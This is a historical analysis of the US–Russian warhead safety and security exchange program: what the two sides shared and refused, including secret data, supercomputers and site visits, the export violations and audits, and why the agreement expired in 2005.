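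The talk that people remembered best was by Jerry Dow of Livermore, on removing high explosive that has stuck to metal parts. In response, a Russian engineer stood up and said, "You have given us a gift." Pulling or cutting the parts apart may set off the old explosive. Rady Ilkaev had raised this problem in December 1992, and White said that the Americans included the talk to answer it. Livermore had spent several years comparing solvents that could separate the parts more safely. Dow described the experiments in full and reported that a common industrial solvent worked well and was better for the environment than the one the laboratory had used before.

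The remark is good evidence that the Russians found the talk useful, but it does not prove that they adopted the method. Ruminer would be very surprised if they had not. White thought the Americans were unlikely to find out whether they had, because a Russian who explained which warheads needed the solvent would have revealed a secret. The talk probably passed the American classification review because it dealt with a method rather than a particular weapon.

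The table below lists the main exchanges from roughly the least to the most sensitive. The order is a judgment based on how much each topic could reveal about warheads or the places that held them.

| Topic | Sensitivity | Direction and form | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blankets, railcars and emergency gear | Low | Equipment, US to Russia | The Americans could audit its use |
| Pulsed power and other basic science | Low to medium | Joint experiments and data, both ways | No classified information or direct weapons applications |
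| Wildfires and accident response | Low to medium | Workshops, visits and procedures, both ways | Unclassified information only |
| Protection of nuclear material | Medium | Equipment, funds and methods, mainly US to Russia | Russian law kept site security secret |
| Aging explosives and lightning | Medium | Papers and talks, both ways | Safety effects only |
| Fences and inventory computers for warhead sites | Medium to high | Equipment and software, US to Russia; design talks both ways | The Russians installed the fences and entered the warhead data |
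| AMIS and TOBOS | High | Joint tests and exchange of devices, both ways | Early tests used an imitation store |
| Criteria for publication | High | Two Russian books; no known joint criteria | Each country kept its own secrecy rules |
| Dismantlement | Highest | Papers, procedures and test results, both ways | Agreed topics and no classified design details |

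## What was refused?

Both governments turned down exchanges that the other side, or their own engineers, wanted. The Americans withheld secret warhead data, fast computers and the details of advanced locks. The Russians broke off talks on exchanging stockpile figures, rejected joint computer models of dismantlement, and kept most visitors away from their warhead plants and storage sites. Some of these refusals protected warhead designs, but others had more to do with embarrassment or with who would control a machine or building once the other side had access to it.

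### Secret warhead data

Restricted Data is the American legal category for secrets about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* bars officials from exchanging such data with another country unless a listed exception applies. Until the 1990s, the exceptions for weapons data covered only countries that contributed substantially to a common defense with the United States. Russia, unlike Britain, did not qualify.

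Congress loosened this rule twice. In October 1992 it let the president publish secret data on the American stockpile if the former Soviet states agreed to release theirs, which would have told the whole world as well as Russia. On 5 October 1994 Congress removed that clause and allowed confidential exchanges instead. Hafemeister credits the change to the defense acts for fiscal years 1993 and 1994, but the notes in the code itself give the October 1994 date. The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* lists four purposes for which the president could now approve an exchange:

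- controlling and accounting for weapons material
- controlling and accounting for the weapons themselves
- verifying a treaty
- setting international standards for classifying nuclear data

The president had to find that the exchange would promote the security of both countries without unreasonable risk. The two governments also had to conclude a formal agreement for cooperation.

The 1994 exception mentions neither Russia nor warhead safety. Officials might have stretched "control" to cover locks and guards, but they could hardly have stretched it to cover parts that fail in a fire. So even with a formal agreement, an American engineer probably could not have told a Russian the secret failure temperature of a weaklink. When the two governments signed WSSX ten weeks later, they kept it entirely unclassified.

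The two governments tried to arrange a classified exchange separately. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin set up a working group on making nuclear reductions open to checking and hard to reverse. On 28 September, a week before the American law changed, they agreed to exchange detailed figures on their total stocks of warheads and weapons material. On 10 May 1995 they agreed to negotiate a regular exchange of such figures, along with mutual monitoring of stores that held material from dismantled warheads. These dates come from their joint statements, but the end of the talks is less well documented. According to Hafemeister, Russia broke off the talks in late 1995 and they never resumed.

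Matthew Bunn, an American specialist in nuclear security, gave three reasons for the failure: the Russian government had inherited a long tradition of secrecy, many American officials were just as unwilling to open their own plants to Russians, and Washington never offered Russia much in return. This is an American analyst's interpretation, but another deal supports his point about incentives. After the United States paid $100 million in advance for uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, Russia accepted closer inspection of the plants that processed it.

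The stockpile figures did not meet the test that both sides treat the information as unclassified, though sharing them would not have revealed a warhead design. The Russian military may also have hesitated to declare a total that it needed two to three weeks to check on paper.

### Fast computers

Russian weapons scientists wanted fast computers to help them assess their warheads under a test ban. In the fall of 1995, two American manufacturers applied for licenses to sell machines to the laboratories in Sarov and Snezhinsk. *Export Controls* (Johnson 1997), General Accounting Office testimony to Congress, cites press reports that the companies were Convex and IBM and that the machines' stated purpose was to monitor pollution in groundwater and the air.

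In early summer 1996 Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, wrote to Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary to complain about the export limits and ask for a more powerful machine, the Convex SPP 2000. O'Leary asked what the computers were for. Mikhailov replied that the SPP 2000 would help maintain Russia's nuclear stockpile and that the weapons laboratories would use the other computers for civilian work.

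American officials measured computing power in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Since October 1995 exporters had needed a license to sell Russia anything above certain limits:

| Computer or limit | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Good desktop computer, 1997 | 200–250 |
| License limit for military buyers | 2,000 |
| Most powerful computer that Russian weapons laboratories probably had | 3,500 |
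| License limit for civilian buyers | 7,000 |
| Convex SPP 2000, fully equipped | 22,275 |

Jerry Freedman, who was working on the exchanges in Washington, told Hecker that a meeting between O'Leary and Mikhailov had left the Russian side with the impression that the United States would provide modern fast computers. Russian officials later said that American negotiators had promised access if Russia signed the test ban, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997) quotes the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, as insisting that no American statement could "be fairly construed" as a commitment.

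A misunderstanding seems more likely than a broken promise. O'Leary's Department of Energy favored the transfer, and its head of defense programs, Victor Reis, lobbied for it, so O'Leary could easily have sounded encouraging. But the department did not issue export licenses.

The Commerce Department returned the applications "without action", which blocked the sales without denying the applications. It told the companies it did not know enough about how the Russians would use the machines. In December 1996 the State Department gave Minatom a different reason, saying the sales conflicted with a policy against exports that supported nuclear weapons work, even indirectly. Rubin later added that helping Russia keep its weapons reliable was "contrary to US policy".

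The request therefore failed the test of whether it served safety or security rather than performance. Mikhailov's candid letter also made it harder to approve the machines meant for civilian work, according to *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* by the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns against the spread of weapons technology.

Monitoring would have been difficult too. The US government could require a buyer to accept inspections, hand over the computer's logs or let Americans monitor it electronically. But laboratory officials told the General Accounting Office in 1996 that some civilian programs resemble nuclear weapons programs, and that only people with weapons experience could tell the two apart. A Russian weapons laboratory could hardly have let American weapons specialists examine every program it ran.

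### The computers Russia bought anyway

Russian laboratories had meanwhile found other sellers. According to Arms Control Today's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998), an IBM subsidiary, helped by two Russian companies, sold Sarov 16 computers in September 1996 and one more in November, for a total of $2.1 million. The Commerce Department acted on IBM's application for a different model in mid-October, after the 16 machines had been sold.

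Silicon Graphics, another American manufacturer, reportedly sold four computers to Snezhinsk that fall for $650,000. Johnson calculated that the laboratory's new machines, linked together, would reach about 9,000 MTOPS, more than the limit for a civilian buyer. License limits on individual computers were therefore a weak barrier, because a laboratory could combine several slower computers into a fast system.

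Mikhailov announced the purchases in January 1997 and said the computers would help keep the arsenal safe and reliable. A ministry spokesman insisted that Russia had broken no American rules. IBM's subsidiary nevertheless pleaded guilty in July 1998. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) also records a civil penalty of $171,000, which brought the total to about four times the price of the computers. Silicon Graphics later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines, according to the bureau.

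Russia refused to return the 16 machines and said it did not know where the seventeenth was. The dispute ended in September 1999, when the Department of Energy announced that the 16 had moved from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center". Arms Control Today put their power at 10,000 MTOPS.

### Locks that disable a weapon

Some advanced coded locks (PALs) disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Without such a limit, a thief who stole a bomb with a six-digit code could try all million possible codes in 58 days, at one every five seconds. If the lock allowed only five attempts, the thief's chance of success would fall to one in 200,000.

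The Americans did not describe these features to the Russians, although they reacted to Russian ideas about similar ones. No formal refusal has come to light, and none of the participants in Hecker's roundtable mentions a request, so the reason has to be inferred. The mechanism is secret, unlike the arithmetic above, and a thief who knew how the lock counted attempts might be able to reset the count. A saboteur could also use the feature to disable American weapons by entering wrong codes.

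A description of the mechanism could have helped someone defeat the sender's own safeguards. The mechanism would also have been hard to explain without discussing the design.

### Computer models of dismantlement

Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF told Hecker that Russian authorities had rejected both joint computer models of dismantlement and work on transparency. He did not name the officials or give their reasons. He cited the refusals as examples of how the exchanges had begun to touch more sensitive subjects.

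The authorities did not object to every model. Voznyuk also said that VNIITF had developed a scenario for verifiable dismantlement and an accompanying model that could be used to train inspectors. Hafemeister lists computer modeling of dismantlement facilities among the subjects of more than 50 contracts between US and Russian laboratories.

They may have objected to the level of detail. A model of a facility can track sealed containers from room to room and check that none goes missing. Its inputs include the number of containers and the time each step takes, but not what the containers hold. A model of the dismantling has to show which part comes off first, what holds it in place and how much force a worker can safely use. That makes it partly a model of the warhead, so engineers cannot explain it without revealing some of the design.

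The Russians turned down work that could have made their own warhead dismantlement safer. Their engineers could still build such a model themselves, but without American advice.

### Visits to plants and storage sites

Russian restrictions on access slowed even projects that Russia wanted. *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (Woolf, 2003) reported that the US Department of Energy had identified 332 buildings in the former Soviet Union that needed better security for nuclear material. By early 2001 the department had helped improve 115 of them, which held about a third of the material at risk. Most of the material was in Russia's closed cities and weapons complex, where Minatom was slow to give the Americans information or let them in.

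The military was even more guarded, but it made exceptions for senior visitors. General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American strategic nuclear forces, toured Russian warhead storage sites in October 1997 and June 1998. He saw fewer technical devices than at American bases and many more guards, and came away without serious concerns. The tours covered only long-range weapons, so he learned nothing from them about the sites for Russia's shorter-range weapons, which may have numbered as many as 12,000. A tour for a visiting general is also a poor test of security, because the hosts have time to prepare.

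The Americans usually accepted a substitute where the Russians would not allow visits. The Russian military put up American fences itself, and engineers tested monitoring equipment in an imitation warhead store in Moscow. The Russians planned to hide the secret isotopic ratio of their plutonium before anyone measured it, by blending plutonium from different stocks and casting it into two-kilogram balls. If they mixed equal amounts with ratios of 0.05 and 0.07 (invented numbers), an inspector would measure about 0.06 and could not work out the original ratios.

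The Pentagon was willing to spend $650 million on a plant for this work, but by the early 2000s Russia had still not accepted the money. Hafemeister thought Russia probably wanted to protect classified information. Foreign construction money often comes with foreign engineers and auditors, and this plant would have received warhead parts before they were disguised.

Russian officials also disliked admitting weaknesses. In September 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former head of Russia's Security Council, alleged that the authorities could not find 100 of their 250 portable nuclear charges. The Ministry of Defense replied that its system made any unauthorized movement of a weapon "impossible", and Lebed appeared to withdraw the claim the next month. The ministry may well have been right that nothing was missing, but it was accepting fences and inventory computers from the Pentagon at the time, which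 suggests it was less confident in private.

Minatom reacted in much the same way in 1999, when the US National Research Council reported that security for Russian nuclear material was worse than earlier accounts had suggested. Officials answered that some Russian safeguards were stricter than American ones. Woolf also mentions reports that some facilities had switched off their alarms to save electricity or avoid false alarms. A visitor who noticed this would learn nothing about how a warhead works, but the discovery would embarrass the host. The host would also have a legitimate reason to keep it secret, because a thief could exploit it.

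Americans limited access as well. Hafemeister notes that American officials visited Russia far more often than Russians visited the United States. This was partly because Russia had more surplus material, some of it poorly guarded, and partly because the Americans were paying and felt entitled to see the results. Many Russians feared that openness would let the stronger country spy on the weaker one, and the imbalance in visits cannot have eased that fear.

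### Refusing help

| Request | Who refused | Ground | Screening question it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret warhead data | United States, by law | Russia was not an ally, and the 1994 exception did not list safety | Is it unclassified on both sides? |
| Stockpile figures and mutual monitoring | Russia | Secrecy and weak incentives, according to Bunn | Is it unclassified on both sides? Do both sides gain? |
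| Fast computers | US State and Commerce Departments | The computers could support weapons work | Does it serve safety or security and not performance? |
| Lock features | United States | Probably the risk to American locks | Would it help someone defeat the sender's own safeguards? |
| Models of dismantlement | Russian authorities | None recorded; probably too close to the design | Can engineers explain it from outside the design? |
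| Visits to plants and storage sites | Minatom and the Russian military | Secrecy, and probably embarrassment | Would it help someone defeat the host's safeguards? |

A country often has to disclose something to receive help, so even one that is short of money may turn down free equipment or advice. A supplier has to know how long a fence will be, an adviser has to know what the problem is, and a government that pays for a building usually wants to see it. The Russians received help more often than the Americans did, so they faced this difficulty more often. When the Americans could supply something without learning much, as with the armored blankets, the Russians accepted it readily.

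The six screening questions do not fully explain the Russian refusals, because they don't cover whether a visit would embarrass the host or whether the host would still control its own building afterwards. Changing the arrangements could sometimes satisfy the Russians on both points, as it did with the fences and the inventory system.

### Politics and technical risk

One could object that the boundary was political all along, and that officials used technical language to justify what they had already decided. The computer dispute partly supports this. By 1999 the Clinton administration had announced new license limits of 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers in Russia and 12,300 for civilian ones. Nothing about warheads had changed since 1995, but fast computers had become easier to buy. The lower limit for military buyers was based on principle as much as prevention. Johnson explained that the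 government might not be able to control such machines, but did not want to support certain military programs.

Officials also decided before they had fully studied the risk. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the Department of Energy completed a study of computers in nuclear weapons programs in June 1998, about 20 months after Commerce had blocked the sales. For other military uses, the government had still not worked out how much computing power would be dangerous in which countries.

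American law even allowed some countries the kind of help it denied to others. The U.S. Code's *Proliferation Matters* bars the Department of Energy from spending money on joint stockpile stewardship with foreign countries, but makes exceptions for Britain and France and for threat reduction work in the former Soviet states. Warheads age by the same physics in all these countries, so the distinction depends on who owns them.

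But there was also a real technical risk. The SPP 2000 was more than six times as powerful as anything the Russian laboratories were thought to have, and the minister had said it was for the stockpile. A laboratory official told the General Accounting Office that the joint safety work did not need it. Refusing was also politically difficult. The administration badly wanted Russia to support the test ban, which gave it a good diplomatic reason to say yes, and O'Leary's department wanted to provide the computers.

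The decision not to help Russia keep its weapons reliable was political, in the sense that it depended on seeing Russia as a possible enemy. Given that decision, officials had sound technical grounds for treating computers differently from fences, because a weapons laboratory can use the same computer to model groundwater or a nuclear explosion, while a fence around a warhead store has only one use.

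## What did the exchanges achieve, and why did they end?

The exchanges gave Russian engineers safety methods and monitoring equipment that they valued and, in some cases, used. The exchanges probably made work on warheads somewhat safer, but nobody can show that they prevented a particular accident or theft. The two governments let WSSX expire in 2005. By then, its work had spread well beyond warhead safety, and a dispute over who would pay for accidents had blocked several related agreements.

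### What the engineers took home

The strongest sign of a lasting benefit is that the Russian military kept introducing some of the TOBOS technology after the joint project ended, when it no longer had a reason to please American partners.

The evidence on dismantlement is weaker. Russian engineers welcomed Livermore's advice on dissolving old explosive, but no American ever confirmed that they used it. John Ruminer, who led the American delegation to the June 2000 workshop, told Hecker that the Americans went home confident that Russian safety procedures were as rigorous as their own, with equally onerous paperwork. This relieved people who had feared much worse, but it also suggests that the exchanges had less to correct than outsiders assumed, though they could still add useful techniques.

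Arkady Brish of VNIIA went further, saying that without the discussions with the Americans, warhead safety would have been "unjustifiably ignored". That is hard to reconcile with Rady Ilkaev's recollection that Chernobyl had already convinced most Russian weapons specialists that they needed better safety technology. The Americans more likely helped the Russians act on a concern they already had. German Smirnov made a more modest claim that is easier to believe. He said the exchange of information enriched both countries' ideas about nuclear safety and brought them closer together.

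Scientific output is easier to measure. Roth (2016) reported in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* that Los Alamos and VNIIEF alone published or presented more than 400 joint research papers. Other physicists can judge those papers, so they are better evidence than anyone's memory. But they came from the wider scientific cooperation, and they show that the laboratories did good physics together, not that they made warheads safer.

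The most visible improvements were in the security of nuclear material. Matthew Bunn, who worked on the problem at the White House in the 1990s, writes in a chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021) that some sites initially had holes in their fences, padlocks that a bolt cutter could open, and no detectors to catch a worker carrying bomb material out in a briefcase. At Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, weeds had almost covered the fence. American and Russian specialists had a modern security system working there by December 1994. *Analysis of Problems and Impediments to Cooperation Between the U.S. and Russia* (2004), a National Research Council paper by Russian experts, reported considerable improvements at more than 25 Minatom facilities.

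This work had its own budget and agreements. People who praise "the exchanges" often mean this work, so they credit WSSX with fences that other programs paid for.

### A decade without a lost warhead

Hecker wrote in *Epilogue* that the Russian complex had no serious nuclear accident and that nobody stole, sold or diverted a nuclear weapon. The complex did lose some nuclear material, though Hecker called the loss minimal. In 1992 a worker at the Luch plant took 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, a little at a time over several months, without anyone noticing. In 1994 police in Prague found several kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car.

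A clean record is weak evidence when the event was unlikely anyway. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a serious warhead accident was 1 percent a year without the exchanges and that the exchanges cut it in half. The chance of getting through ten years safely would then be:

- without the exchanges: 0.99^10, or about 90 percent
- with the exchanges: 0.995^10, or about 95 percent

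Ten years without an accident would be almost no evidence that the exchanges had worked if the danger was small to begin with, but stronger evidence if it was large. Suppose the risk of an accident was 20 percent a year and the exchanges halved it. The chance of a decade without an accident would then be 11 percent without the exchanges and 35 percent with them, or about three times as high. The record is therefore stronger evidence for Hecker, who had been almost certain there would be an accident, than for Paul White, who had called accidents extremely unlikely.

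Even on Hecker's view, something other than the exchanges could have lowered the risk. The Nunn-Lugar program supplied armored blankets and safer railcars, and Russian workers kept doing their jobs. In CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, Hecker said the primary reason for the good outcome was "the Russian nuclear workers and the Russian nuclear officials", who often went six months without pay. He helped start the cooperation and had every reason to credit it, so his putting the Russians first carries some weight.

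WSSX's timing also limits how much it can have achieved. The first workshop took place in November 1995, and by the end of 1996 Russia had brought home the last warheads from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The workshop on dismantlement came in June 2000, too late to explain why Russian workers had taken warheads apart safely through the 1990s. Earlier contacts and deliveries of equipment may have helped during those years, but the formal exchange of safety methods can have made a difference mainly afterwards.

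### What the auditors looked for

Congress's auditors came closest to independently checking whether the exchanges had helped Russia's weapons program. Before an expected Senate debate on the test ban treaty, Representative Floyd Spence had asked them whether Russia and four other countries were using joint programs to help their nuclear weapons programs.

The auditors' 517 contract abstracts covered only some of the Los Alamos and Sandia contracts. Between August and December 1997 the auditors also read trip reports, cables and intelligence reports, and the Department of Energy's intelligence office gave them classified briefings. They found no export licenses in the government's database for fiscal year 1997 that allowed the weapons laboratories to send goods directly related to nuclear weapons to any of the five countries.

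The General Accounting Office reported in a letter of 20 February 1998 that it had found no evidence of joint stockpile stewardship with any of the five countries, because the work with Russia was limited to safety and security. The Departments of Energy, State and Defense agreed with the letter.

The auditors answered a narrower question than the one Spence had asked. They established what kinds of cooperation existed, but did not report on whether Russian specialists had learned something useful to their weapons program. They could hardly have found this out with their method, because an abstract describes what the two sides plan to do and leaves out what an engineer says over dinner or how the other side's experts react to an idea.

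Some subjects were also hard to judge from a summary. Yuri Barmakov of VNIIA named neutron generators among the most constructive areas of joint work. These devices help start the chain reaction in nuclear weapons, and oil companies also use them to study the rock around a well. An auditor could read an accurate abstract about a civilian generator and still not know how much of the engineering would carry over to a weapon.

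The letter also covers only the early exchanges, because the auditors finished before the dismantlement workshop and most of the laboratories' work on transparency, when the subjects became more sensitive.

Neither the auditors nor the participants in Hecker's roundtable describe any secret leaking through WSSX. Hecker wrote that the laboratories had managed the dangers without compromising either side's national security information. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF said the first contacts, before WSSX, had reassured the Russians that sensitive information would not leak. The evidence is stronger because people on both sides were satisfied, and each side knew its own secrets best. But these people had all helped run the work, and a government that discovered a leak might well have kept it quiet.

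In the participants' accounts, the closest thing to a disclosure is the remark about the smell of old warheads, which broke no rule. If other information leaked, it may also have been through small remarks that an audit of contracts would not find.

### The critics' case

Hecker wrote that by 2016 many Americans were asking whether their country should have left Russia to deal with its failing nuclear complex alone. Some of the objections dated from the start of the programs.

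One claim was that American aid freed Russian money for weapons. This is true only to the extent that Russia would otherwise have spent its own money on the same needs. If the United States bought a fence for $10 million, and Russia would have spent $2 million patching the old one, the aid freed $2 million. In the early 1990s, Russia would probably have spent close to nothing at many sites, since Bunn found that they had little money for security.

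The objection has more force against contracts that paid the weapons institutes directly, because money that keeps an institute open supports everything it does. In 1996 VNIIEF was earning money from American contracts and also bought its IBM computers for $2.1 million. Even if the contracts did not pay for the computers, they left the institute with more to spend overall. Defenders could reply only that the alternative was worse. Hecker called the state of the Russian complex in the 1990s the most dangerous situation in nuclear history, and thought that helping its scientists was justified.

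Critics also suspected that the exchanges were a cover for spying. Americans worried about Russian visitors to their laboratories, but the Russians had more to complain about. According to Bunn, American experts eventually visited most of Russia's warhead storage sites and most of its buildings with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, all of which had been closed to foreigners. The Russian experts who wrote for the National Research Council objected that Americans working with VNIITF on the security of its nuclear material had asked for too much detail about the stores, including analyses of their vulnerabilities. A sponsor needs such analyses to decide which weaknesses to fix first, but they could also help a thief plan a break-in.

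The two sides addressed this partly through access agreements that let the Americans see only enough to confirm that the work was done. Bunn adds that Russian experts visited nearly all the major sites of the American weapons complex in return. The Russian navy also insisted on keeping the cooperation itself secret. Byron Gardner, who led the American security work at the navy's sites, recalled in Roth's account that the team could not tell even its colleagues at the laboratories what it was doing. The information was unclassified, but the Americans protected it as if it were secret.

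Critics also complained that the American laboratories screened foreign visitors carelessly, and this became a national controversy in 1999, when the Cox report accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. Better background checks might have caught an intelligence officer posing as a scientist, but they would have made less difference to WSSX, because the Russian delegates openly worked for weapons institutes and everyone expected them to report home. Protecting secrets depended instead on limiting what the American hosts said, and classification officers reviewed the American papers before the most sensitive workshop.

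### The renewal of 2000

When the two governments renewed WSSX in 2000, they agreed to cooperate on dismantling warheads. White told Hecker that they had deliberately made the wording ambiguous.

The original agreement already covered safety and security during dismantlement. The new wording could also cover transparency, which raises different questions. A safety engineer needs to know how to separate two parts without setting off the explosive, whereas an inspector needs to know whether the object is a warhead and whether its owner might reassemble it later.

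The agreement's ambiguity made it easier to sign, because neither government had to say how much it would reveal. The engineers then had to decide this for each project. VNIITF alone took on nearly 50 projects in the new areas, and the laboratories ran dozens of workshops and studies on transparency.

Bukharin's *The changing Russian and US nuclear weapon complexes* described experts developing ways to monitor dismantlement in case the two governments decided they wanted them. In March 1997 the presidents agreed at Helsinki to pursue a third START treaty, and the laboratories studied how inspectors might confirm that a warhead no longer existed. The governments never concluded that treaty. The much shorter one they signed in 2002 contained no such inspections, so it did not require the new methods, which White said remained on the shelf.

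According to the Russian experts' paper, both governments were to blame for this. The Americans started the work and were flexible, while the Russians tightly restricted what they would reveal. Later the Russians were ready to be more open, but by then the Americans had lost interest. Rodion Voznyuk of VNIITF remembered the Russian authorities rejecting transparency work. The two accounts may be compatible, because the paper does not date the change in the Russian position and different officials may have held different views.

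### More laboratories and more supervision

Under the renewed program, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, two American laboratories that did not design weapons, also began working with VNIIEF on methods for detecting and identifying nuclear material. Civilian Russian institutes joined too. According to Alexei Sokovishin of VNIIA, attention shifted toward counterterrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

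Vorontsova said that working with the two additional American laboratories let VNIIEF carry out costly experiments, but she complained that the topics had strayed far from warhead safety and security. Some contract proposals now resembled those of the Nuclear Cities Initiative, an American program to create civilian jobs in Russia's closed cities, and this worried Rosatom, the agency that had replaced Minatom in 2004.

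The Sandia veterans gave Hecker much the same account. Greg Mann said that the Americans had lost focus. Richard Smith recalled a large increase in funding around 2000, much of it for work that Sandia did not consider part of WSSX. Robert Huelskamp said that the program had lost its "X", the exchange. Money from the Department of Energy's nonproliferation programs went to the Russian laboratories but not to the American ones, headquarters pushed for smaller projects, and the two defense ministries began to disengage.

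Roger Hagengruber, who had paid for Sandia's first contacts with the Russians, gave the harshest assessment. He thought the American government had become involved naively and wasted money. Companies and former officials had tried to profit from the connection, and Russia's security service had become less accommodating in response to what it saw as "nuclear tourism."

These complaints come mostly from people whose laboratory lost influence when others joined, so their preference for the early years is to be expected. The complaints are more persuasive because Vorontsova agreed with them, and as a Russian official she had no stake in whether Sandia or Oak Ridge got the work.

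Jerry Freedman, who managed the scientific cooperation from Washington, recalled that funding and the range of permitted topics were both shrinking by the start of fiscal year 2003. This need not conflict with Smith's memory of new money, because Freedman was describing the cooperation under the Reis–Ryabev protocol and Smith was describing nonproliferation funds that arrived about two years earlier. Senior officials kept endorsing the work, but this did not reverse the decline that Freedman saw. According to the *Historical Overview of Lab-to-Lab Interactions*, General John Gordon of the Department of Energy proposed more collaboration in a May 2002 letter to Lev Ryabev, this time without mentioning the test ban, and Ryabev agreed that August.

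### Who paid and who decided

Money caused resentment throughout. The negotiators had expected both countries to contribute, but Russia could not afford much in the 1990s. VNIIEF did pay for some projects itself. Vorontsova compared the inequality to the sword of Damocles hanging over the relationship. Bunn explained that because the Americans paid for most of the work on securing weapons and materials, they had more say over what to do and how. The cooperation left many Russians who had not taken part with the impression that their country was weak and needed help to look after its own weapons.

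The Russian experts' paper instead described the laboratory contracts as mainly a "one-way street", with money going to Russia and scientific information going to the United States. Huelskamp, on the American side, was unhappy that the money went only to Russia. Both sides therefore had reason to feel that the bargain was unfair.

Barmakov also noted that contacts with the American laboratories were slowing down in the early 2000s, just when VNIIA could have become a more equal partner. As its finances improved, its interest had shifted from earning money to solving scientific problems.

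### Who would pay for an accident

Under the 1992 umbrella agreement for the Nunn-Lugar program, if an American contractor working at a Russian plant dropped a container of plutonium and contaminated the building, Russia would have to pay for the damage. According to the Russian experts' paper, this was so even if the contractor had caused the damage on purpose.

Russia had accepted these terms in 1992, when the agreement could take effect on signature. A 1995 Russian law then required parliament to ratify any international agreement that conflicted with Russian law, and Russian civil law makes the guilty person pay for damage. Russian negotiators were willing to exempt Americans from liability for nuclear accidents within the limits of the 1963 Vienna Convention, an international treaty on nuclear damage, but not from liability for every kind of damage or for deliberate harm.

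The United States wanted the 1992 terms in every new or renewed agreement. Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses* reports the American concern that officials and contractors did not have enough protection from lawsuits. For this reason, Washington declined in July 2003 to renew a 1998 agreement on plutonium research. The agreement behind the Nuclear Cities Initiative expired two months later.

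Both positions were reasonable. A company might refuse to work in a dilapidated foreign plant if one accident could bankrupt it, and a parliament might not agree to pay for damage from a foreigner's sabotage. In *U.S. Contribution to the Report on Overcoming Impediments to Cooperation*, Burns and Gottemoeller observed that legal rules written for one good purpose can obstruct another.

WSSX seemed less exposed to this dispute, because Article 7 already ruled out claims over the information the two sides exchanged. But by 2003 the laboratories were also signing contracts for experiments and equipment. Voznyuk said politicians told VNIITF that year not to sign any new contracts. Freedman recalled that worries about liability had made contracts harder to approve in both countries, and that the Russians wanted a more formal agreement than the 1996 protocol.

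The governments eventually found ways around the problem in programs they considered important, but they made no such arrangement for WSSX. The Arms Control Association reported in 2005 that the two sides had made significant progress, although the United States was still trying to place the full burden on Russia. In 2006 they extended the Nunn-Lugar agreement. According to The Irish Times' *US, Russia renew deal to decommission weapons*, they kept the old terms for current projects and promised to address Russian concerns in future ones. That year they also signed a separate liability agreement for plutonium disposal, which NNSA's *U.S. and Russia Sign Liability Protocol* presented as removing a legal hurdle.

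### Why the agreement expired

Hecker asked the participants about the rival explanations. Many Americans blamed Russia for tightening its security, while others, including some Russians, blamed the United States for raising new questions about liability. Not all the participants blamed the other country. Several Americans blamed their own government's management, and Vorontsova acknowledged that increased security measures had played some part.

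| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The program lost its focus | Why its original supporters at Sandia and VNIIEF became frustrated | Why the governments did not simply return to the original topics |
| The liability dispute | Why new contracts became difficult in 2003 | Why the governments settled the dispute for other programs but not for WSSX |
| Russian security tightened | Why visits and sensitive projects became harder | Why other work on nuclear security expanded after 2005 |
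| The program had done its job | Why few people in government fought for it | Why specialists on both sides wanted to extend it |

Tighter security in both countries was certainly a nuisance. Americans had to request a visit to a closed Russian site 45 days ahead. After September 2001, the United States required Russian visa applicants to attend an interview in Moscow, a journey of about 1,500 kilometers for a scientist in Snezhinsk.

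But a general collapse in relations cannot explain why WSSX expired when it did, because the two countries were doing more together to protect warheads and materials at about that time. Bunn dates the "full flowering" of their cooperation on nuclear security to the period after Presidents Bush and Putin met in Bratislava in February 2005. Bunn places the slowdown in the late 2000s, when Russia's economy had stabilized, the most urgent work was finished, and the security services had gained influence.

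WSSX most likely ended because it had become too unimportant to rescue. It was small, its purpose had become unclear, and the two governments disagreed over liability. They overcame that disagreement when billions of dollars of dismantlement or tons of plutonium were at stake, but they had less reason to compromise over an exchange of technical papers and modest contracts. They also no longer had the commission led by Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, which had got stalled projects moving in the 1990s. The Bush administration had chosen not to continue it.

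Vorontsova said that the program, judged by its 1990s objectives, had "exhausted itself". Smirnov recalled that specialists in both countries had tried to extend it. Both accounts can be right, because the original safety agenda was largely complete and the specialists wanted to move on to other things.

### After 2005

The two sides kept trying for several years. In 2006 the Americans proposed two additional documents, on intellectual property and liability, but long discussions produced no legal basis for new contracts. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Rosatom, suggested dropping the expanded wording of 2000 and negotiating a separate agreement on basic and applied research. The American laboratories had started no new WSSX projects by 2006 and finished the old ones by 2009.

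In 2013 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear energy research and development, which was closer to what Kiriyenko had wanted, but they hardly had time to use it. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy, and Russia responded by ending nearly all cooperation on nuclear security. Bidgood and Potter's volume records a few exceptions, including work with the Russian nuclear regulator and the return to Russia of highly enriched uranium from other countries.

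For a time both governments still wanted to cooperate, but on different things. Hecker wrote that Washington would have continued joint security work but blocked work on science and nuclear energy, while Moscow welcomed science and energy but no longer wanted Americans involved in the security of its own complex. Each treated the work the other wanted as a favor. Even the personal contacts that had outlived WSSX depended on government permission, and the weapons scientists could no longer meet or attend each other's conferences. In 2015 Hecker's Russian co-editors told him that politics no longer allowed them to publish a joint book about the cooperation.

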